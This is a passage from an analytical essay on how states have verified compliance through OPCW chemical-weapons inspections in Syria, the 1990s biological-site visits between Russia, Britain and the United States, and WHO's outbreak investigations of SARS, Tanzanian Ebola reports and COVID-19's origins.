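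These teams needed Syria's consent to visit places under its control, but an attack leaves evidence that a government cannot easily withhold. After sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the fact-finding mission judged the town too dangerous to visit. Instead, it interviewed survivors, attended autopsies in Turkey, and sent samples from victims and the surroundings to laboratories. Investigators also studied photographs of craters and munition fragments, satellite images, and records of aircraft movements.

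The joint investigation then compared the Khan Shaykhun sarin with samples of a sarin ingredient from Syria's declared stockpile and found matching impurities. Syria had handed over that ingredient for destruction in 2013 and 2014, so its earlier cooperation provided evidence that investigators later used against it. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* also describes hexamine, a stabiliser in Syrian sarin, as a technical signature linking government forces to the attacks on Ghouta and on the town of Latamneh.

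Assad's government never cooperated with the Investigation and Identification Team. The team still blamed Syrian forces in its first three reports, and its fourth blamed the Islamic State group for an attack in 2015. The fifth report, published in January 2026, found the Syrian air force responsible for an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. France (2026) noted that this was the team's first investigation in which Syria had cooperated. Cooperation presumably made the work easier, but the team had already reached similar findings without it.

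Investigators working from outside often received samples from rescuers or opposition groups and could not watch the collection themselves. Russia repeatedly attacked their findings for this reason. Disputes over findings continued even when investigators reached the scene. The fact-finding mission visited Douma two weeks after the attack there and concluded that the weapon was probably chlorine, but two former OPCW inspectors publicly challenged how it had reached that conclusion.

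Investigations of this sort also address a narrower question than the assessment team did. Fragments in a crater may show who dropped a bomb, but they rarely show how many more bombs the air force has or where it stores them.

### What turned up after Assad

OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 sites as part of its programme, and the OPCW has information pointing to more than 100 others. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with the programme's former experts.

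The first results were mostly traces. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September 2025 that samples from one site contained evidence of nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*. Inspectors had also sampled decaying, buried barrels that August. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in them, and further samples in January 2026 revealed a second.

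The main discovery came in May 2026, at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. The OPCW reported dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, reports more than 70 rockets and bombs, and lists sarin ingredients, mixing equipment and hexamine among the other finds. In June, Nakamitsu told the Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*).

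Syria amended its declaration the same month. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites for the new finds. In July the Executive Council restored the rights Syria had lost in 2021. In August inspectors checked that the stored items matched the amended declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were the first chemical munitions the OPCW had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014.

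According to Syria's state news agency, the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference in November that a team had just identified what it believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The agency also reports that a Syrian minister at the same meeting announced the destruction of a first chemical missile and showed delegates a piece of it (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

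In January the Syrian government gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents, followed in March by three more containing over 7,500 pages. By October Syria put the total at around 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). The assessment team had been asking for records for a decade. Reading them will take time, but inspectors can use them to find places they might not otherwise have thought to sample.

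### Confirmed suspicions and open ones

The discoveries confirm that the assessment team was right to doubt the declaration, but outsiders can learn much less from them about how large the hidden part of the programme was.

| Earlier suspicion | What inspectors have found since 2024 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Syria kept undeclared munitions | More than 70 rockets and bombs | How many others exist, and where |
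| It left out production and storage sites | One more production facility, now declared | What happened at most of the 100 or more suspected locations |
| It made agents that it did not declare | Two agents in buried barrels, and a nerve agent ingredient | How much it made, and whether any is left |

The 42 munitions that Syria declared in June were empty. They count as chemical weapons under the convention because of their design, but inspectors can learn little from them about the large quantities of agent that worried the assessment team. Assad's government had also told inspectors that it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them. Inspectors could never verify this. Given the small number found so far, the old government may have told the truth about most of those bombs, used them in chemical attacks, or hidden them elsewhere.

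Some of the remaining evidence may already be gone. Inspectors in the Aleppo area in January 2026 learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a location Syria had reported to them. The army opened an investigation, which was still open in May. The regional war forced OPCW staff to leave Syria for several weeks in the spring. Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, said in September that Israeli attacks had at times halted the work and put the teams in danger, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Security Council meeting.

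Inspectors still depend on the host government's cooperation. The new government has the same legal duties as the old one, but the visits go well because it wants them to. Like South Africa's government in 1993, it gains from being believed. It also has an advantage that South Africa's government lacked, since whatever inspectors find will embarrass its enemies. The OPCW's current work covers the old government's programme up to December 2024, so it does not show how Syria's present rulers would respond to questions about their own conduct.

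Russia, which had protected Assad at the OPCW, urged the Security Council in June to treat the finds with caution and accused the organisation of rushing to assign blame. Independent checks on the finds are reasonable, whatever Russia's motives. But OPCW teams took part in the searches, and investigators had already linked these types of rockets and bombs to government attacks, so it seems unlikely that the evidence was planted.

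### The inspection nobody requested after Douma

The question of whether a tougher procedure could have found these weapons sooner came up well before Assad fell. On 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they associated with Syria's chemical weapons. One was Barzah, and the other two were storage sites outside Homs. Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, asked why the allies had not requested a challenge inspection if they knew enough about these buildings to bomb them.

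Greengarden argues that they should have. The earlier inspections of Barzah were a poor test of the site because they came after long notice and inspectors did not see some of the rooms. Under the challenge procedure, Syria could have kept inspectors out for only about five days, instead of the 37 it gained in 2017. Inspectors could also have looked for stocks of chlorine with no plausible civilian purpose. If Syria had refused, it would have broken the convention openly.

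The missiles, by contrast, could destroy the evidence along with the buildings, and Greengarden notes that many people considered the strikes illegal. The strikes did not end the programme either. The Pentagon admitted that Syria had probably kept some ability to launch chemical attacks. After a similar American strike on an air base in 2017, Syrian aircraft were taking off again within hours.

Some of the allies' reasons for not requesting an inspection have to be inferred. They wanted to punish the attack and deter another one quickly, and an inspection could do neither. The fact-finding mission was already on its way to Douma, so a second team might have seemed redundant, even though the two would have had different tasks. Using an untried procedure at Barzah would also have put the procedure's credibility at risk. The site had already passed two inspections, Syria could have claimed a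 lawful use for any chlorine there, and a third clean result would have helped Assad.

Two months later, the same governments backed the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team. That choice makes sense given their experience, because the new team could work from witnesses, samples and images without waiting for Syria to grant access. But the search for hidden stocks stayed with the assessment team, which still had to negotiate its visits.

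The 2026 finds weaken the case for a challenge inspection at Barzah, but not for one elsewhere in Syria. Inspectors found the munitions in northern coastal and central areas, while Barzah is near Damascus, in the south-west. An inspection at either of the two sites outside Homs, in central Syria, might have come closer. Each request covers only one site, and the allies may not have known which site to name. Even with the new government's help and the old government's papers, the OPCW has yet to visit most of the 100 or more places on its list.

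## Biological sites: visits exchanged by Russia, Britain and the United States

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, but unlike the treaty that entitled OPCW inspectors to be in Syria, it provides no inspectors and no procedure for checking that members comply. When Britain and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of running a large secret programme, they had to negotiate access. Between 1991 and 1994 their experts visited seven Soviet and Russian sites, and experts from Moscow visited eight in the West. The British and Americans saw much that looked like weapons work, especially to people who had already heard about it from defectors, but their hosts could dispute all of the evidence.

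The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification was deliberate. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection of its weapons until the mid-1980s. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled in his memoir that the military opposed any controls but told the politicians to go ahead and sign: "without international controls, who would know anyway?" Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, quotes the memoir and adds that, after the convention came into force, Moscow set up most of the institutes that violated it.

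### The defector from Leningrad

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. Western intelligence agencies gathered further signs of a biological weapons programme during the 1980s, but many academics doubted them. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run a Leningrad institute that officially worked on vaccines and crop protection, but according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), he was developing equipment and production methods for weapons.

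The institute belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government founded in 1973 as a civilian cover for military work. Leitenberg reports that Biopreparat had 18 scientific institutes and 25,000 workers. It also made ordinary medical products, and outsiders could not tell what share of its staff worked on weapons. Christopher Davis, who debriefed Pasechnik for British defence intelligence, says in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the programme included plague and smallpox for use against whole populations.

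The British and American ambassadors confronted the Soviet foreign ministry in April 1990. President Mikhail Gorbachev denied that there was a biological weapons programme but invited the two governments to send a team. David Kelly, a British microbiologist and the only person to take part in all the visits, wrote in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* that the governments first had to agree on the sites, the length of each visit, the conditions of access and the visitors' vaccinations. He wrote that the Soviet authorities used the delay to clean up and prepare cover stories.

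| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | British and American | Biopreparat institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway Proving Ground, Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff, all once part of the American weapons programme; a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania |
| October 1993 | British and American | A veterinary virus institute at Pokrov; a chemical plant at Berdsk |
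| January 1994 | British and American | A chemical plant at Omutninsk; Obolensk again |
| February–March 1994 | Russian | Pfizer sites in Indiana and Connecticut; an animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York; Evans Medical in Liverpool |

### A dented steel door

The British and Americans chose the first four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well. Their team had two weeks to visit sites from Leningrad to Siberia. The hosts took any photographs themselves, allowed no video and spent much of the time on speeches. The visitors could not work through documents, and the two sides argued about samples.

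At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol chambers, where researchers test how germs behave as a fine mist. Davis's group got into another chamber, a six-sided steel room with a door like a submarine's. It was dark inside, and the hosts said the bulb or the switch was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a small torch, one of the hosts grabbed it and held on for several minutes, apparently taking it for a secret sampling device.

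The inside of the door was heavily dented. Davis asked what had caused this if nobody had set off explosives in the room. The hosts replied that the door had not fitted well and that workmen had used a hammer.

Davis thought the answer was absurd, but the dents alone could not prove that the institute had broken the convention. Even if an explosion had made them, the team would have needed residues to show what the charge had dispersed, and the hosts had had months to clean the room. Even traces of plague might not have been enough. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the convention bans biological materials unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Defence is a permitted purpose, so a government may spray germs in a chamber to test a mask or a detector. To show that Obolensk was designing weapons, the visitors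 would have needed its plans and test records, or a staff member willing to talk.

The same problem came up in Leningrad, where the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines, which can reduce a dried germ to a breathable powder, were for grinding salt. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, the visitors learned more from an unguarded remark than from the equipment. Technical staff admitted that they were doing research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Davis recalls that his group had to wait in a room for about an hour while staff telephoned around the site. The only legitimate Soviet stock of the virus was in Moscow, so the admission was harder to explain away than a test chamber.

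The British and American governments settled most of these doubts with help from a second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side. After moving to the United States in 1992, he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. The visits also gave Western governments more confidence in Pasechnik, whose descriptions of the sites proved accurate. But a government that distrusted both men, or had never heard their evidence, would have had to choose between the Western account and the Soviet one.

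### What the Soviet visitors concluded

Moscow asked for visits in return and chose the four American sites that its team visited in December 1991. The United States had ended its weapons programme in 1969, but much of the infrastructure remained. The Soviet team saw decaying storage bunkers, derelict lines for filling weapons, production fermenters and partly dismantled test chambers. At Dugway, in Utah, it found open-air test grids in working order. The team concluded that the Americans had mothballed their programme rather than abandoned it.

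Kelly considers this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations, and says the Dugway grids had been used for defensive work around the 1991 Gulf War. At least one of the visitors, Alibekov, privately agreed with the Americans and was astonished to find that they had kept to the treaty, according to a press review on Frontline's website.

Still, the Soviets had some grounds for suspicion. American spending on biological defence research had risen more than fivefold between 1980 and 1986, and some Americans had asked whether the research was crossing into offensive work. Leitenberg's interviews with officials suggest that Soviet intelligence never believed the United States had given up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union also kept idle equipment at civilian plants, ready to produce germs at short notice, so its officers may have assumed that the United States did the same.

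### The Trilateral Statement and its small print

In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, admitted to "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned any further violations. Defectors soon told Western governments that work was continuing. After talks in Moscow in September, the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time.

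*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) quotes an American official who described a "blanket invitation" to see entire facilities, take samples, interview staff and record video and audio. The official also said the United States would receive Russian visitors at civilian sites only if its own first visits went well.

In practice, the terms were much tighter. A May 1993 agreement to protect trade secrets limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access. Each round covered four sites, although American intelligence had counted 16 known or suspected facilities in 1992 and soon raised the figure to 20. The parties then disagreed about what counted as one site. The visitors were worried about other organisations that shared the grounds of the Berdsk and Omutninsk plants, but Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the team could go to a neighbouring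 building only by giving up one of its other visits.

The host was supposed to get 24 hours' notice, but because travel was difficult, it sometimes heard on a Friday about a visit the following Monday.

The visitors nevertheless saw more than they had in 1991. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, aerosol chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and stronger containment than the current work required. An encyclopaedia article, *Soviet biological weapons program*, reports that Pokrov had five underground concrete bunkers holding hundreds of thousands of hens' eggs for growing virus. Vaccine makers also grow virus in eggs, but they seldom need bunkers. These features were stronger evidence than a dented door because they were expensive and had no obvious commercial use. They showed what the plants could once have done, but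 not what Russia intended to do with them in 1994.

Hardly any of this reached the public at the time. The teams reported only to London and Washington, and their reports were still classified in 2002. In April 1994 a British minister told Parliament that the three governments could exchange information only in confidence (Hansard, 1994). A later answer in Hansard gave the dates of the visits but withheld the names of all the sites, including the Russian ones, on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

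### Russians at Pfizer

For their second round, the Russians chose mainly civilian sites. The Pfizer property at Vigo, Indiana, had been a wartime factory for producing anthrax and filling weapons. Kelly judged that its remains clearly dated from the 1940s. They were still standing because of the cost of demolishing them. Pfizer was so worried about trade secrets at its site in Groton, Connecticut, that it admitted the visitors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened.

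Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to harm Pfizer's business. In April, however, Radio Moscow reported that the company was "producing biological weapons" and modernising old equipment to do so. Russian diplomats argued in 1995 that American drug companies were giving their government a standby capacity to make germ weapons. A fermenter that makes antibiotics can also grow bacteria for weapons, so neither Pfizer nor Obolensk could disprove such a claim by showing its equipment.

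The visit to Evans Medical went more smoothly. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. Its managers, accompanied by advisers from two British ministries, gave the Russians the access they asked for. The British government was satisfied that the visit had cleared the company. It helped that Evans had a simple, true explanation that its records and staff could support, and experienced officials to help present it.

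### Why the visits stopped

Gorbachev's first invitation was unconditional, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected return visits. Reciprocity helped persuade the directors of secret institutes to let foreigners in, and Kelly concedes that it kept the process going. It also let Moscow keep making counter-accusations, and it changed the process from an inquiry into one country's violations to an exchange between apparent equals.

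The dispute over military sites did more damage. Biopreparat was only the civilian side of the programme. Its former deputy head says in a Frontline interview, *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, that the Defence Ministry stored the weapons at its own facilities, and no Western team entered any of these. The governments spent much of 1994 negotiating rules for such visits. Proposals included a two-day limit and a requirement that both sides approve the objectives in advance. Britain and the United States gave Russia a confidential history of their own former programmes, but the presentation they received in return fell well short of what they had expected. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open the military sites that August. By May 1996 no visit had taken place, and Russia gave the alleged standby capacity in American drug plants as its reason for the delay.

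By then few leaders were willing to spend much effort on the problem. President Bill Clinton had raised it with Yeltsin twice in 1994, but it competed with other issues with Russia on which agreement was more likely. The last step was a letter from Russia's foreign minister to the US Secretary of State in April 1996. Washington never answered it, and so shares some responsibility for letting the process lapse.

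Russia dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk changed at least part of their work. Kelly is unsure how much of this resulted from the visits, because Russia's economic collapse was also forcing institutes to find civilian customers.

Accounts of the military side still conflict. Izvestiya's *Everything That They Say About Us Is a Myth* (1998) reports that General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who ran the Defence Ministry's biological directorate until 1992, personally supervised the destruction of all its laboratories, buildings and production lines. Another general said in 1992 that there had never been stockpiles, but *Biohazard*, the memoir Alibekov published under the name Alibek, describes hundreds of tonnes of anthrax. South Africa had also dismantled its nuclear weapons before inspectors arrived, but they could still weigh the uranium. Inspectors have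 no comparable stock to measure in a biological programme, because a laboratory can destroy a tonne of bacteria and grow more from a single vial.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

While the visits were failing, the convention's members began to negotiate a permanent system, and from 1995 they worked on a legally binding protocol. According to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, the protocol would have provided for declarations, on-site visits and challenge investigations. It therefore resembled the chemical weapons regime, whose challenge inspections have never been used. By 2001 the chairman had reduced a heavily disputed draft to a 218-page compromise.

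On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) notes that few governments had expected Washington to reject the form of the negotiations as well as the draft.

In a speech printed in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued largely by comparison with chemical weapons. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and easy to recognise, so inspectors can visit all of them, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, he argued, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, which were always changing. Members would therefore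 declare a nearly random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Mahley added that visits could expose defence research and trade secrets, since even a production line's layout might be valuable to a competitor.

The American objection is convincing about routine visits, which would have had little chance of finding a hidden laboratory. It is weaker against challenge investigations, because the accuser would choose the site, just as the British and Americans had reasons for choosing Obolensk. Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide useful, accurate or complete information. The visits to Russia partly support this claim, since they never gave a complete picture, but the teams saw enough to confirm much of Pasechnik's account.

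Kelly writes that the hostile reaction to the Pfizer visits from the company, and later from the American drug industry's trade association, also contributed to the US rejection of the protocol. But the protocol had other opponents, and the talks might have failed even with American support. Mahley quoted one delegation that wanted to delete the references to commercial secrets, and there were demands for an end to separate export controls.

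### Verification talks in 2026

Governments put verification back on the convention's agenda only in 2022, when they created a working group to consider it and six other subjects. The group decides by consensus. In February 2026, CBW Events reported general agreement that next year's review conference should set up another working group, on compliance and verification. Members disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to focus on the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted it to cover more of the convention, and some of them wanted to include the promise of peaceful cooperation.

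By late August, negotiators had provisionally agreed nearly all of the verification passage and 93.5% of the whole report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Russia and Iran had objected at recent sessions, and the United States had questioned the wording on legally binding measures.

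The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December. Any government can still block the report, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that members would then not be bound by the paragraphs they have already accepted. If the report passes, the new group could start discussing verification methods after the 2027 conference, but it would have no power to carry out inspections.

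## Disease outbreaks: WHO teams that enter by invitation

Governments have never agreed on inspectors for biological weapons, but nearly all have promised to report dangerous outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 197 parties, a government must tell WHO within a day about any event that might become an international emergency. WHO can also question a government based on a rumour. But its experts cannot enter a country, a hospital or a laboratory unless the government agrees.

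In disease control, states must make declarations but may refuse visits. China admitted WHO teams during the SARS outbreak of 2003 and again during COVID-19. Tanzania withheld details of a suspected Ebola death in 2019. Once a host had decided to cooperate, visiting experts quickly learned how a disease was spreading and how severe it was. They have learned much less about how COVID-19 began, and the answer might embarrass China.

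### A duty to report and an offer to visit

The regulations date from 2005, and the latest amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The article numbers below follow the amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

Article 6 requires a state to notify WHO of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern" within 24 hours of assessing it. To decide, officials answer four questions in an annex about whether the event is serious, is unusual, might spread abroad, and might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If two answers are "yes", the state must notify WHO and then keep sending the details it has, "where possible" including laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths. Article 7 extends the duty to unexpected events "irrespective of origin or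 source", which would include a laboratory accident. Article 8 says the state should keep WHO informed even in doubtful cases.

The 24-hour period starts only when the state has assessed the event, so the national government can still meet the deadline even if a city official withholds a worrying report for three weeks.

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from newspapers, doctors, neighbouring governments and other sources without waiting for the state concerned to notify it, though it must consult that state before acting on them. Under Article 10, WHO asks the state to verify the reports, and the state has 24 hours to reply and send whatever information is available.

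The International Health Regulations define "verification" as a state's own confirmation of what is happening on its territory, so WHO verifies a rumour by getting a statement from the government. In arms control, verification means checking the government's statement, as an IAEA inspector does by weighing uranium.

WHO can join an on-site assessment of an outbreak only if the state accepts its offer to collaborate. Article 10 requires WHO to make this offer, which may include international help for the national authorities "in conducting and coordinating on-site assessments". Article 13 provides for similar offers later in an emergency. Even if the state accepts, its own officials remain in charge of the assessment.

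WHO has two ways to respond to a refusal. It can share what it knows with other states if the risk is great enough, and the Director-General can declare an international emergency over the government's objections. Under Article 12, the two sides have 48 hours to agree on whether the outbreak is such an emergency. If they don't agree, the Director-General decides after hearing from a committee of experts. A declaration can bring the host much unwelcome attention, but it does not give WHO teams access to hospitals. The Ugandan newspaper New Vision describes WHO as "without authority to compel action by countries".

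Article 11 generally bars WHO from passing a state's notification on to other states until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread. The rule encourages governments to report early, but it can also leave WHO with information that it cannot yet share with other states.

### SARS in China

Most of these powers grew out of the SARS outbreak. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong province, China, in November 2002. The 1969 regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report a new kind of pneumonia and did not report it.

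On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong in a week. WHO asked the government about it. The next day the health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths, and it soon added that the outbreak was under control. WHO experts reached Beijing on 23 February, but China did not let a WHO team travel to Guangdong until early April.

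The virus had left the country by then. A doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel on 21 February and infected other guests, who carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO could now study SARS in places that welcomed its help. Doctors in Hanoi and Hong Kong described the symptoms, and by late March laboratories in several countries had identified a new coronavirus as the likely cause. But researchers abroad could not find out how many people were ill in China.

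On 2 April WHO advised travellers to put off all but essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first time it had given such advice. China gave the team permission to visit Guangdong at about the same time. But the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said Beijing had only 12 cases. A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, knew that was false and wrote to two television stations. They did not broadcast the letter, but Time magazine published his account on its website. According to Jiang, one military hospital alone had 60 SARS patients.

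Beijing's military hospitals did not answer to the health ministry, and its figures left out their patients. WHO's team asked to visit the hospitals and got in on 15 April, on condition that it not reveal what it found in each one. The next day the team estimated that Beijing had between 100 and 200 cases, against an official total of 37. Even this estimate was too low. Hospital staff told Time that managers had hidden dozens of patients from the visitors, putting some in ambulances that drove around the city and moving others to a hotel.

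On 20 April the government dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's case count to 339. Officials began publishing daily figures, and WHO teams travelled widely in the provinces. By July the worldwide outbreak was over, after about 8,100 known cases and 774 deaths.

China's leaders were under several pressures in those weeks, and they have never published their discussions. WHO's travel advice hurt trade and tourism, and its timing suggests that it helped to open Guangdong. The bigger change came after Jiang's disclosure and the team's public estimate. Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao had become president and prime minister only in March, so they could blame the earlier concealment on other officials. The most important reason was probably that concealment had stopped working, since a dozen countries had patients, foreign laboratories had the virus, and Chinese doctors were talking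 to reporters.

WHO had relied on unofficial reports and issued travel advice without any clear basis in the 1969 regulations. Its member states approved of this afterwards. In May 2003 they asked the Director-General to take such reports into account, and in 2005 they wrote the practice into the new regulations.

### Naming a silence in Tanzania

WHO used those powers against Tanzania in September 2019, during a large Ebola epidemic in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 10 September it heard unofficially that a woman in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, had died of suspected Ebola. Further unofficial reports described a positive test and other people falling ill. On 14 September the government told WHO that there was no Ebola in the country. It did not send clinical details and declined to have a foreign laboratory check the samples.

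On 21 September WHO published a statement describing the whole sequence of events, including the unofficial reports and the government's denial. WHO said that Tanzania had not supplied the details despite several requests, and that WHO itself had too little information even to suggest what the illness might have been.

The statement allowed other countries to take precautions. Doctors in the region knew to ask feverish patients whether they had been in Dar es Salaam, and Britain and the United States warned their travellers. Tanzania denied hiding anything and summoned WHO's representative to explain. No wider outbreak followed, so the government may well have been right that there was no Ebola, but a confirmatory test abroad would have settled the question within days.

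Publicity has had mixed results in Tanzania since then. In the spring of 2020 the government stopped publishing COVID-19 figures. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, publicly urged it to resume in February 2021, but it did so only after President John Magufuli died and Samia Suluhu Hassan succeeded him. In January 2025 WHO announced a suspected outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in the north-west of the country. The health minister denied it, citing negative tests. Less than a week after the announcement, Hassan confirmed a case with Tedros beside her. New test results may explain the change as well as WHO's announcement does, but Hassan's government was evidently more willing than Magufuli's to admit an outbreak.

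Tanzania had practical reasons for caution, since tourism is one of its main sources of foreign income and reporting an outbreak can lead to travel bans. After South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Under the regulations, states should avoid unnecessary travel restrictions, but WHO cannot stop them from imposing restrictions, just as it cannot force a government to report an outbreak.

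### The first missions to Wuhan

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. WHO asked the government for information on 1 January. China sent it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline in Article 10. A small WHO team from Beijing and Manila visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January.

A much larger mission followed from 16 to 24 February 2020. *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), describes a team of 25 experts from China and seven other countries. The team visited hospitals, laboratories, railway stations, a food market outside Wuhan and local disease control centres in several cities, and some members also went to Wuhan.

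These experts learned a great deal in nine days. China then had about 75,500 reported cases, far more than any other country, and had records of how the virus passed between relatives and how patients fared. The mission could tell other governments that around 80% of confirmed patients had mild or moderate illness and that most of the spread doctors had traced was within families. It could also describe the control measures China was using. It published its report within days, when most countries had few cases or none.

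Both sides wanted that information to get out, because China could show that its lockdowns were working and foreign governments needed to prepare. The mission was not sent to find the origin of the virus, although its report listed the source of the first infections among the gaps to fill. The mission also looked at routine surveillance data and found no sign of an earlier outbreak, but it could not establish why flu-like illness had increased in Wuhan at the end of 2019.

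### A joint study with joint authors

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked for an investigation of the virus's origin. WHO and China agreed in July that Chinese scientists would do the first round of studies, and that international experts would review the results and help plan the next round. The experts did not arrive until January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases.

Each side had 17 experts. The visitors spent two weeks in quarantine and about two more in Wuhan, where they met early patients and went to hospitals and laboratories. They spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for bat coronavirus research. They also saw the Huanan Seafood Market, to which doctors had traced many of the first cases. City authorities had closed and disinfected it a year earlier.

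Chinese researchers had identified 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. Of those with a known exposure history, 32.8% had a link to the Huanan market, 22.6% had been to another market and 44.6% had not been to any. The WHO team asked for each patient's anonymized records, but Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said afterwards that they received only a summary.

The individual records matter because of how doctors had found these patients. Under the first official definition, a suspected case needed pneumonia with fever, an abnormal lung scan, an abnormal white cell count, and no improvement after three days of antibiotics. But a patient linked to the Huanan market could qualify without meeting the antibiotic criterion. Doctors were therefore more likely to count someone who had been to the market than someone equally ill who had not, and they could miss anyone with a mild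 cough entirely. With the original files, the visitors could have applied one definition to everybody and seen whether the market still stood out, which they could not do from a table of percentages.

The Chinese side had also searched about 76,000 records from late 2019 of patients with fevers and chest infections. It picked out 92 possible cases, tested blood from those it could reach, and reported that none had had COVID-19. Finding fewer cases than one might expect in so many records could mean that the virus was not there yet or that the search was too narrow. Both sides agreed that the search needed repeating, because the researchers had again relied on an early definition of the disease.

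Because the two sides wrote a single report, each had to accept every conclusion. The hardest argument was over a possible laboratory accident. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, told Danish television that summer that his Chinese colleagues had not wanted the report to mention one. Shortly before the end of the visit, they agreed to include it on condition that the report did not recommend studying it further. In the published text, the team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely".

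Tedros distanced himself from the first of these judgements on the day the report came out, 30 March 2021. He said the team had struggled to get raw data and the laboratory question needed more investigation. The United States, Britain and 12 other countries complained in a joint statement that the experts had lacked complete, original data and samples.

The report still contained more than China had published before, including maps of where the early patients lived. Researchers abroad later read the locations off these maps. According to WHO's advisory group, they found that an unexpectedly large share of the patients lived near the Huanan market, including patients with no known link to it. The outbreak may have started there, or nearby hospitals may have looked harder for cases. Telling which would again require the original files.

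### The second phase

In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in the area of the first cases and more work on Wuhan's animal markets. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected the plan six days later. He said the focus on a laboratory accident showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance towards science.

China says it has already shared what it had. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese half of the joint study, said that experts from both sides had seen the same data, but that Chinese law did not allow the visitors to copy or photograph some of it. Zeng said China had not handed over the original records in order to protect patients' privacy. Chinese officials also point out that the team they admitted had judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, and they want the next stage of the search to be in other countries, particularly the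 United States.

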